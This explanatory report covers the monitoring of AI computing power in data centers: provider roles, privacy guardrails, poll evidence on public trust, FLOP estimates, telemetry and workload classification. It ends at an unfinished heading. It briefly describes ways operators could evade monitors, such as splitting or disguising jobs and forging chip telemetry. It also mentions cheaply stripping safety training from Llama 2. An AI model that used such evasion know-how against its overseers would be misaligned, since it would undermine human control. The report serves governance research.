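# Public trust and safeguards in the monitoring of data center computing

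## What data center compute monitoring is and why it needs public confidence

Data center compute monitoring is the practice of checking who uses large amounts of AI computing power, where the hardware is, and what it is running. "Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs AI systems. Engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations, and one operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation). The monitor may be the company that rents out the machines, a chip maker, a government agency or, in some proposals, an international body. Outsiders can rarely check a monitor's work, so they have to trust that it collects only what it claims to collect and seldom mistakes a lawful customer for a suspect one.

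### Chips, data centers and the case for watching them

An AI chip is a processor built for the huge numbers of simple parallel calculations that AI needs. The best-known kind is the GPU, originally designed for drawing graphics. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the power draw of the largest AI clusters of the time at dozens of megawatts. A 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon's cloud division had just announced would need more than 25 megawatts. Some AI developers own their data centers, but most rent time on hardware run by another company, called a compute provider. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated that market in 2024.

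Developers use compute in two phases. In training, a model learns from vast amounts of data, and the total FLOP used is the usual measure of a training run's size. In inference, the developer runs the finished model to answer users' requests. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives so many answers that most AI compute goes to running models. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of that share from the chip designer Nvidia (80 to 90 percent) and Amazon's cloud division (90 percent). The figures are several years old and come from the companies themselves. If they are even roughly right, training is the less common activity on the machines that a monitor checks for large training runs.

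AI depends on compute, data and algorithms. Monitoring focuses on compute because data and algorithms are files and ideas, which nobody can reliably recall once someone has published them. Hardware differs in four ways, according to Sastry and colleagues. It is detectable, because a large cluster needs a large building and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count the chips, and each chip has a known speed. Finally, few firms make it, and a single manufacturer produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, bases the case on the first three properties, so the argument has changed little in two years.

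Compute monitoring has weak points, most of which its proponents concede. A satellite can locate a data center but cannot show anything about the models inside, and most data centers also host work unrelated to AI. Chips give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot detect them at a border as they can uranium. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. Some dangerous changes need hardly any compute. For example, researchers used $200 and one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose files Meta had made public. Monitoring can therefore reach the developers of the largest models but is unlikely to reach everyone who could do harm with a smaller one.

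### Where, who and for what

Monitoring schemes can cover where chips are, who is using them, or what they are running. Location matters most for export controls. A government might keep a registry of chips or send inspectors, and Nvidia's tracking tool also monitors location. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who is renting compute and who stands behind a company that rents it, as banks must do for account holders. The US remote-access rule of 2026 concerns this kind of rented access. The most ambitious schemes monitor the workload, meaning the job that runs on a group of chips. A monitor that does not read the customer's code or data has to infer the type of job from outside signs such as power draw and network traffic, a technique called workload classification.

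Knowing only one of a chip's location, user and workload does not settle the other two. A chip can be in a permitted country while a prohibited customer rents it over the internet. A customer with valid documents can run a job it has not declared. Governments therefore have a reason to keep adding checks, and each one gives the monitor more information about people who have done nothing wrong.

Compute providers are the obvious candidates to carry out many of these checks, because they already hold much of the information. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed four roles for them:

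- As **securers**, providers protect buildings, networks and customers' models from thieves and saboteurs.
- As **record keepers**, they retain high-level data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- As **verifiers**, they actively check customers' identities and claims. A customer might declare that it is training several small models and not one large one; the provider compares the actual usage with the declaration and flags a mismatch.
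- As **enforcers**, they slow, limit or cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments, but in 2024 compute providers' roles were at very different stages of readiness. Heim and colleagues rated record keeping highly feasible because providers already keep such records for billing. They thought providers could probably recognize large training and inference jobs, but could not confirm what data a customer had used without looking at its files. Providers could readily close an account but could not shut off one particular model.

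The roles also require different amounts of trust. Customers want their provider to keep intruders out, but they have more reason to worry when it inspects their work and can stop it. Heim and colleagues try to reduce this worry by keeping reporting to the government separate from all four roles. In many cases, a provider would keep its records and hand them over only in response to a warrant or a specific violation. Their scheme also covers only customers working on the most capable general-purpose models, whereas the US cloud rule proposed in January 2024 would have required providers to identify every foreign customer.

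The problem is harder when the provider and the developer are the same company, or close partners, as Microsoft and OpenAI were when Heim and colleagues wrote. Both then gain from fast progress and have a motive to report falsely. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspection for such cases. The provider's own word will not be enough for the public here, so someone else has to check its reports.

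### The guardrails of 2024

Sastry and colleagues broadly favored using compute to govern AI, but they also gave an early list of its risks: loss of personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and too much power for whoever controls the chips. They proposed five guardrails, which are a useful first statement of the safeguards any monitoring scheme might need.

1. Leave out small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute. By their estimate, data center AI chips were less than 1 percent of the high-end chips made in 2022 and about 0.00026 percent of all chips, so a rule can aim at them and leave nearly all other computing alone.
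2. Use privacy-preserving practices and technology. Identity checks can stop at customers who directly buy large amounts, and can draw on signs such as chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are networked. In the ideal case the regulator would receive a single bit of information: compliant or not.
3. Control compute only where prevention is justified, which means harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Fines and liability can deal with the rest.
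4. Revisit thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, to loosen them as well as to tighten them.
5. Attach substantive and procedural safeguards, in statute if possible. The substantive ones limit which controls a regulator may impose, what information it may demand and from whom. The procedural ones include public comment on draft rules, whistleblower protection, inspectors general and consumer advocates inside the regulator, judicial review, advisory boards and public reports.

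The case for monitoring depends heavily on its restriction to industrial-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues wrote that 10^26 operations, the US reporting threshold of the time, would cost a cloud customer at least $100 million. That estimate was cautious, since their own inputs (Nvidia's H100 chip at 30 percent of peak speed, at about $5.60 an hour) give more than $500 million. On the same inputs, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated size of the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4, would have cost roughly $105 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP around $52 million. No private individual and hardly any university laboratory spends such sums. But a dollar buys more operations every year, so a fixed threshold will gradually take in smaller firms, and the promise to monitor only the largest depends on updating it.

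Sastry and colleagues give no figure for how many lawful customers a monitor may flag by mistake, and the only remedy they name for those customers is the courts. The single-bit report was an aspiration in 2024, which they qualified with "if feasible and secure". Until such technology works, legal limits and outside oversight have to provide more of the protection.

### Why governments and companies want more of it

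Some of the demand for monitoring comes from training thresholds. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required US developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, but a lower threshold in the EU AI Act remains in place. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Such thresholds depend on accurate figures, but Ansari points out that the EU and US rules, like the UK's voluntary arrangements, rely on companies' self-reported numbers, and that none of the three jurisdictions has an independent technical way to check them.

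Export controls created a second demand for monitoring. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed smuggling chips, buying chips that fell outside the controls, and renting compute from a cloud provider as ways around the rules. A sales license doesn't prevent a chip from being moved after delivery or identify who logs in to it. These gaps led to interest in chips whose location can be verified and in cloud providers that check who their customers are.

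Employees of the leading AI developers made the newest demand on July 28, 2026, in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprinted the full text along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and stressed that the signers want the means to slow down later and are not calling for a slowdown now. He also cited Andrew Trask's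 rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 4 percent of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed. The letter is evidence of what many senior people want, but it is much weaker evidence of what ordinary employees want and doesn't measure public opinion.

The letter does not mention compute, but monitoring was soon part of the discussion. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that frontier companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving outside customers, with third-party auditors verifying the reports. This would require much more monitoring than a threshold does, since the auditor would need to understand how a company uses all its machines, not just the size of one training run. Lifland argues that a company could evade almost any limit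 on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it is in tension with the 2024 guardrails. Any unmonitored cluster could be used for forbidden work, so there will be pressure to monitor smaller ones.

### Whose confidence, and what they can withhold

"Public trust" here means the trust of citizens, data center customers, and foreign governments, who want different things. Publication may reassure citizens but alarm a customer with trade secrets. A strict confidentiality agreement may satisfy that customer, but a foreign government could still wonder what the monitor's own government can see.

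The public can withhold political consent, and without it a monitoring scheme has no lasting legal basis. Executive Order 14110, which rested on presidential authority, lasted fifteen months before a new administration ended it. The repeal did not come from a popular revolt, but a scheme with broad support would have been harder to drop. Fist, Khan and colleagues answered the letter in August 2026 with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They fear a backlash that produces badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers, and want any new policy to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussion in September 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun described public anger about data centers merging with worry about AI safety. It is unclear whether this would increase or reduce support for monitoring, because people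 who dislike data centers may well want them monitored but still object to giving the job to the companies that own them.

Verification works best when customers truthfully declare what they are running. A customer who distrusts the monitor can split a job among several providers, disguise it, or take its business to a country with less oversight. The first two options are expensive for the largest developers. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer whose new model needs ten times the compute threshold would have to spread the training over more than ten providers to stay under it, and disguising a job wastes compute. An ordinary lawful firm can more easily take its business abroad. If enough of these firms leave, the monitor can no longer observe them and its home country loses their business.

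Foreign governments can withhold market access by barring a provider from public contracts or forbidding the transfer of personal data. They can also build their own data centers, as India, Japan and the UK were exploring in 2024. They have grounds for suspicion. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to assist national intelligence work, and US surveillance orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy. The United States could in turn refuse advanced chips to countries that reject its oversight scheme, but only while it and its allies lead in making them. A treaty would need active cooperation, because each side would have to let the other verify what happens in its data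 centers.

No one knows how many customers or countries would leave in response to oversight. Heim and colleagues call for research on how readily the compute market would shift. Warnings about such departures, including their own, are so far based on incentives and the experience of other industries.

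## What surveys and experiments show about trust in monitoring

No pollster appears to have asked people in 2025 or 2026 whether they would accept monitoring of data center computing. Pollsters have asked Americans about chip exports, audits of AI systems and the pace of AI development, and large majorities want more oversight. Pollsters have not asked what data a monitor should be allowed to collect, or how many lawful customers it would be acceptable to flag by mistake. Nobody seems to have surveyed data center customers either, so we can only infer how they would react.

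### The nearest questions

The closest match is a question about the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. On June 18, 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a US nonprofit that polls on advanced AI, told 1,023 likely voters that the bill would make exporters of advanced AI chips add checks and "report signs that chips are being sent to banned countries or users". In its *Export Control Toplines* (2026), 60 percent supported the bill, 15 percent opposed it and 24 percent were not sure. Two other export bills in the same poll drew 63 and 66 percent support, although one concerned chipmaking equipment in allied countries and the other concerned congressional oversight. The similar results suggest that most respondents were reacting to the shared aim of keeping chips from rivals and gave little thought to the method. The institute did not mention in its question that a check might track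 a chip's location, or what would happen to a buyer reported by mistake.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey about monitoring AI systems rather than the hardware. In March and April 2025, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults rated how important it is that the most capable systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 48 percent chose 10 and 78 percent chose at least 6. The question included a good purpose and a "responsible" overseer, so it would be surprising if many people had objected.

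*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a more demanding test, in which 1,202 US adults received a briefing with arguments for and against before giving their views. The survey, conducted in July and August 2025, covered AI that makes decisions in fields such as hiring, banking and welfare. It found that 78 percent would let the government audit programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems, and 74 percent would make companies disclose on request how they had trained them. A majority found the main objection convincing, that disclosure violates companies' right to privacy, but most people still supported disclosure, so awareness of a privacy problem need not destroy support. However, the secrets at stake belonged to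 the companies whose AI was under examination, whereas compute monitoring would also expose customers who have nothing to do with risky AI.

Support for pausing AI development varies a good deal with the options pollsters offer. In September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico, asking whether to pause the development of more powerful AI or continue it. Between 45 and 51 percent in each country chose a pause, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US poll released the same month, gave respondents four options. Only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 US adults, reports that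 very few want to stop AI completely. A pause would probably require checks on computing power, but none of these published results shows whether people would accept inspections to enforce one.

American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup polled. People can like AI and still want it regulated. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 70 percent thought AI needs regulation (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025).

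### Whom people would trust with the job

Sargent and colleagues also asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues treat as giving no opinion, though it could just as well express distrust of everyone on the list. Among people who picked another option, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public-private one. People who rated monitoring as more important were more likely to prefer a multinational partnership and less likely to prefer private firms. This is mildly encouraging for a shared monitoring body, although the question did not separate operating AI from monitoring those who operate it.

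Public confidence in any single candidate to do the monitoring is low. A Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 found that 67 percent of US adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent have little or no confidence in US companies to develop it responsibly (reported in The Next Web, 2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent expressed little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found in June that 20 percent of Americans had high confidence in large technology companies and 9 percent in Congress. The largest compute providers are large technology companies, so a scheme that relies on their word alone would start with little public trust, and giving the job to the government instead would not obviously help.

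Low trust in government does not seem to make people oppose AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of a 2023 US survey, found that people who trusted the government more also supported regulation more. The difference in questions may partly explain the difference in results, since the first survey asked whether AI requires regulation in general and the second included stronger measures such as bans. Neither survey measured how people react when a regulator they distrust starts collecting data.

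Distrust would also affect how people receive a monitor's own statistics. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust information from federal agencies fell from 18 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2026, the largest fall among 15 sources. In the same poll of 1,036 adults, described in AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 19 percent were highly likely to consider something factual if federal agencies had verified it, and 13 percent if a business had. The share was highest for information based in data. These answers concern information in general, but they suggest that an official assurance that "we rarely flag lawful customers" would convince few people unless outsiders could examine the numbers behind it.

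### Data centers and surveillance

Opposition to local data centers among US adults rose 12 points in 2026, to 61 percent, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. The center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable over the same months, so the new opponents were probably reacting to local concerns, such as energy costs. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how the public views monitoring.

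A June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters tested the effect of rules more directly by varying the alternative to a local ban on data centers. When the alternative was allowing data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent preferred the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems are subject to guardrails. These guardrails combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and help for workers such as retraining (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The survey cannot show which of these changed people's answers, and retraining alone may account for some of the 19-point drop. The package also regulated the companies running AI but included no protection against whoever would monitor them.

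YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a February survey of 1,063 US adult citizens, found that 29 percent trusted the National Security Agency, which runs much of the country's electronic surveillance, and 29 percent distrusted it. In 2023, Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of US adults were concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them. Most people will never rent a large cluster, so they may worry less about monitoring aimed at companies. But those companies hold the public's data, and people who realized this might worry more. Foreign customers have even less reason to trust US agencies, and China has accused an American chip maker of selling chips with backdoors.

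### Experiments that change the rules

Surveys can show that people who like oversight also like AI regulation, but testing whether a safeguard raises trust requires varying the safeguard while holding everything else constant. Lundgren and Tallberg came closest to this with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between two hypothetical policies with varying features. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a policy's chance of being chosen.

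In an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, respondents chose between regulations for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A policy that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Whether government or companies were in control, and whether control was international or national, had effects only about a quarter as large. These effects also varied by country. Respondents in Brazil leaned slightly toward self-regulation by companies, those in China preferred national control, and those in the United States had no clear preference between national and international control. The results give some support to a monitor with a narrow safety purpose, and less to any particular kind of institution. The experiment did not test audits, rights of appeal, or disclosure of rules and error rates, the safeguards that matter most for monitoring data centers.

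Older experiments on transparency, conducted outside data center monitoring, do not support the common assumption that disclosure builds trust. In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) compared participants in the Netherlands and South Korea who received different amounts of information about government policy. The effects on trust were mostly small and sometimes negative. One plausible reason is that more information shows people a government's delays, compromises and mistakes as well as its achievements.

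Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 online students whose classmates graded their essays, with an algorithm adjusting the grades. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less. Explaining the procedure restored their trust, but adding the raw scores and the details of the calculation reduced it again. The explanation made little difference to students who got the grade they expected. If this carries over to compute monitoring, an explanation matters most to customers the monitor has just flagged, and a long technical disclosure may be worse than a short one. However, a study of about a hundred students' reactions to grades is weak evidence for how to treat a company facing an investigation, whose lawyers would want the details.

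A monitor that publishes its error rates may lose trust by doing so. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people used an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust its output, even slightly. This gives some indirect support to letting flagged customers correct the record, although adjusting a forecast is a much smaller matter than contesting an accusation.

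### Fair treatment and the corporate customer

A larger body of research, on procedural justice, shows that people judge an authority by how it reaches a decision as well as by whether the decision goes their way. Thibaut and Walker (1975) first studied this in experiments on legal disputes, where people were more satisfied with a procedure that let them present their own side. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their encounters with police and courts. Those who felt fairly treated were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, even after an unfavorable result. Researchers usually divide fair treatment into a chance to be heard, neutral decisions, respect, and signs that the authority means well.

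Random breath testing is the most useful comparison with compute monitoring, because police stop large numbers of drivers and nearly all of them are sober. In the Queensland Community Engagement Trial, Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 police operations in Australia either to the usual brief test or to a script that explained the purpose, invited questions and thanked the driver. Drivers who heard the script rated the encounter as fairer and reported better views of the police. But when MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach in Scottish road checks, drivers were less satisfied than those who got the normal treatment. A good script is evidently not enough, and much depends on how officers deliver it. Both trials relied on drivers who chose to return a questionnaire.

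These effects carry over even less well to companies. One leading explanation for them is that people who are treated respectfully feel like valued members of the community, and a company has no such feelings. Its managers do, but they answer to owners, customers and lawyers, who care about delay, leaks and lost business. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), who studied managers of Australian nursing homes, found at most a weak relation between perceived fairness and later compliance. Unlike a driver at a roadside check, a cloud customer can also leave for another provider.

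Some parts of procedural justice should matter to companies as well as individuals because they also improve the outcome. A chance to explain an unusual workload may prevent a wrongful suspension. A neutral reviewer reduces the risk that a provider uses monitoring against a competitor. Politeness and good intentions probably matter much less to companies. The findings about individuals are likely to apply more fully to small firms and university laboratories, where the person who receives the notice may also own the project.

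### Being believed and deserving belief

None of this research can show that a monitor deserves trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of a person or institution. She argued that the sensible aim is to trust only the trustworthy. A monitoring scheme's poll results can depend on its publicity, or on whether people dislike the government that runs it, rather than on how well it protects information.

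Pew's figures show how far trust can depend on politics. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the order had reversed by February 2026, after a new president had taken office. His AI policy may partly explain the change, but it is hard to believe that evidence about the government's performance raised one party's confidence and lowered the other's. People can also keep trusting an institution that no longer deserves it. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families over childcare benefits for years before this became a national scandal, and an opinion poll during that time would not have found the errors.

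Judged only by public acceptance, the evidence favors a check by someone other than the provider or the developer. Respondents who had heard the objections supported government audits, and 86 percent in the Quinnipiac University Poll would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Both results concern oversight of AI companies, so they support auditing the monitor itself only by analogy. The case for giving flagged customers a quick explanation and a right of reply is reasonable but indirect. Publishing rules and error rates has the least support as a way to raise trust. The better reason to publish them is to let outsiders find out whether the monitor is doing its job, even though they may conclude that it is not.

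Researchers could test directly, and at low cost, how safeguards affect trust. They could describe the same compute monitoring scheme to everyone and randomly add an outside auditor, a right of appeal or a published error rate, while also varying whether the error rate is good or bad. If respondents became more trusting after reading about a bad error rate, they would be responding to the act of disclosure rather than its content. The sample should include people who buy computing power for companies, since they decide whether customers cooperate or leave.

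## What monitors collect and what it reveals

A monitor can learn a good deal about a large customer without opening its files. Compute providers keep billing records, and they measure power and network traffic to keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of others. They found that providers already held most of the data needed to estimate the size and type of a job, and shared some records with outside companies for purposes such as fraud prevention and marketing. Monitoring would therefore often put existing data to new uses and let more people see it.

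The table lists the main kinds of data, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Data | Who already holds it | What it can show | What it cannot show | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and chip-hour records | The provider | The most computing a customer could have done | What the chips did | Budgets and growth plans |
| Hardware configuration | The provider | Whether the cluster suits large-scale training | Whether the customer trains on it | The scale of a coming model |
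| Facility power | The data center operator and its electricity supplier | How busy the site is | Which customer or model is using the power | Expansion plans |
| Chip telemetry | Some providers | The likely type of job and how hard the chips worked | The purpose of the job | When a run starts, stalls or ends |
| Network traffic volumes | The provider | Which machines work together, and whether they serve outside users | What the messages contain | Engineering methods and demand for a product |
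| Attestation reports | Whoever requests them, often the customer | That a chip is genuine and runs particular software | What unfamiliar software is for | Links between one customer's jobs |
| Code, data and model weights | The customer | Almost anything about the job | How someone will later use the finished model | Trade secrets and personal data |

The order is approximate because a physical measurement reveals more as it gets finer. A monthly electricity total exposes little about a customer, while a sensor that samples one chip's power cable millions of times a second may expose details of the model.

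### Bills and hardware orders

Billing records are the hardest data for a customer to falsify. A customer can give a false name or address, but the provider counts the chips and the hours. The records also show what hardware the customer ordered. In 2024, an order for tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network strongly suggested that the customer planned a large training run, although the same cluster could instead train a dozen small models or answer users' requests.

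Ansari points out that each provider's records cover only its own customers and miss computing that companies do on their own premises. The records are also commercially sensitive. A rival that learns of a sudden order for more chips may infer that a new model is coming, and some compute providers compete with their customers.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A monitor can turn these records into a rough estimate of a training run's size:

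operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. It is always well below 100 percent in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a customer rents 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. The fastest version of the H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At full speed the cluster would perform 8,000 × 1,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 operations, or about 2.9 × 10^25. The estimate then depends on utilization. Heim and colleagues used 34 percent in one of their examples, and the other two values here are assumptions chosen to show the effect of utilization.

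| Utilization | Estimated operations | Compared with the EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8 × 10^24 | Well below |
| 34% | 9.8 × 10^24 | Just below |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10^25 | Above |

The bill is identical in all three cases, so it cannot show whether this customer crossed the threshold.

Peak speed is uncertain too. Heim and colleagues calculated that about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization would reach 10^26 operations. Their figures imply a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. With the higher peak used above, the same cluster would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Versions of the chip differ in speed, and the H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A monitor that has only the bill does not know which arithmetic the customer used.

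The formula is more reliable for ruling customers out. Even at full 8-bit speed, an H100 needs about 1.4 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. A provider can therefore use billing records, without examining telemetry, to rule out any customer that used fewer chip-hours, unless that customer also rents chips elsewhere.

For the remaining customers, the monitor could measure utilization instead of assuming it. The H100 already contains counters that track operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest operator, because engineers designed them for debugging and anyone with firmware access can reach them. He cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even an accurate count would cover everything the chips did, including failed runs and answers to users,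 so the monitor would also need to know what kind of job was running.

### Power, telemetry and traffic

Electricity use is the crudest of the physical signals. EU rules required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their 2023 energy performance by May 2024, along with figures for data traffic and storage. Electricity totals help show where large sites are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-class chips and reports that satellites reliably find sites above that size but may miss smaller ones. At that rate, the 8,000-chip cluster in the example would draw about 8 megawatts. Satellites might miss it, even though it could cross the EU's training-compute threshold in six weeks. A site's total electricity use also doesn't show whether the site is being used for AI training, climate simulation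 or financial modeling.

Telemetry comes from the individual chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings, taken once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the flow of data into and out of the chip. Nvidia's GPUs have provided these readings for several generations, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the job. Rahman and Tajdari call them privacy-preserving because they include no code, training data or model weights.

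Physical measurements can reveal more than readings taken once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models, and others that reconstructed users' text. One research team worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, which is where Gargiulo and Kulp attach their own monitoring probe, so a company would have good reason to ask who keeps the raw recordings.

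Monitors may not need such fine recordings. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 samples, their classifier's accuracy fell from 97 to 95 percent. They did not test whether the lower rate also defeats the attacks, and it was still about 38,000 samples a second. But the result suggests that a scheme could set a maximum sampling rate with little loss of accuracy.

An external probe has a clear advantage over telemetry because an operator with full control of a machine can forge the chip's readings or replay old ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores another way to address this problem, by timing calculations and memory access on the chip. Both methods let outsiders learn more about a machine. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, warn that tools for monitoring advanced hardware could also be used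 to spy on people who use that hardware lawfully.

Network traffic reveals some of what power and telemetry do not. Heavy traffic between two machines suggests that they are working on the same job, and the pattern shows how engineers have divided a model among the chips. Traffic to and from the internet tends to be light during training and heavier when a model serves users. Traffic volume can show how quickly a product is growing, but not what anyone wrote. Logs that include addresses may also identify the customer's own clients.

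### Attestation reports and customers' files

An attestation report covers less than telemetry but is harder to fake. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a report on the chip's identity and the software loaded into it. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do data center processors from AMD and Intel. The signature is good evidence of which program ran, but a monitor that has never seen the program cannot use the signature to learn what it does. If the report includes a permanent chip identity, the monitor could also use it to link a customer's jobs over many months.

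Customers might use the same hardware to prove one fact, such as having run a required safety test or left out a forbidden dataset, while keeping everything else secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes this among the ways to verify a job without direct access to code or data. Heim and colleagues thought it promising in 2024 but noted that nobody had fully validated the techniques in commercial use.

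Direct access to the customer's files would let a monitor answer most remaining questions, but it would also expose an AI developer's most valuable assets and possibly personal data about people who have never heard of the provider. Providers' terms generally prohibit such access unless the law compels it or the provider needs it to keep the cluster working. Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable.

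### How workload classification works

Workload classification depends on physical differences between training and inference that are regular enough for a computer program to learn. Both pass data forward through a model. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Finally, it updates the weights, which mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

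Heim and colleagues set out how a provider might do this in practice. With some details from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, the process looks like this:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a leading model. It runs known jobs on each of them and records the signals with the correct labels.
2. A program learns to connect signals with labels. Rahman and Tajdari's summarizes each stretch of readings with measures such as average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. It then passes the summary to 400 decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no tests.
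3. When a customer runs a new job, the trees' combined votes produce a label, such as "training", and a confidence score.
4. The provider, which has already checked the customer's identity, compares the label with what the customer declared.
5. If the two conflict or the confidence is low, a person looks into the case and may ask the customer to explain.

Someone has to decide how confident the program must be before it flags a job. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low threshold and accept more false positives, and a provider to set a higher one to avoid bothering lawful customers. A high score does not mean a violation is likely, because training a model is legal and becomes a regulatory matter only when the run is large enough or the customer has hidden it.

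A provider that asks all large customers to declare what they intend to run will build up a list of their research plans, which it could not have learned from bills or power meters.

### How accurate the classifiers are

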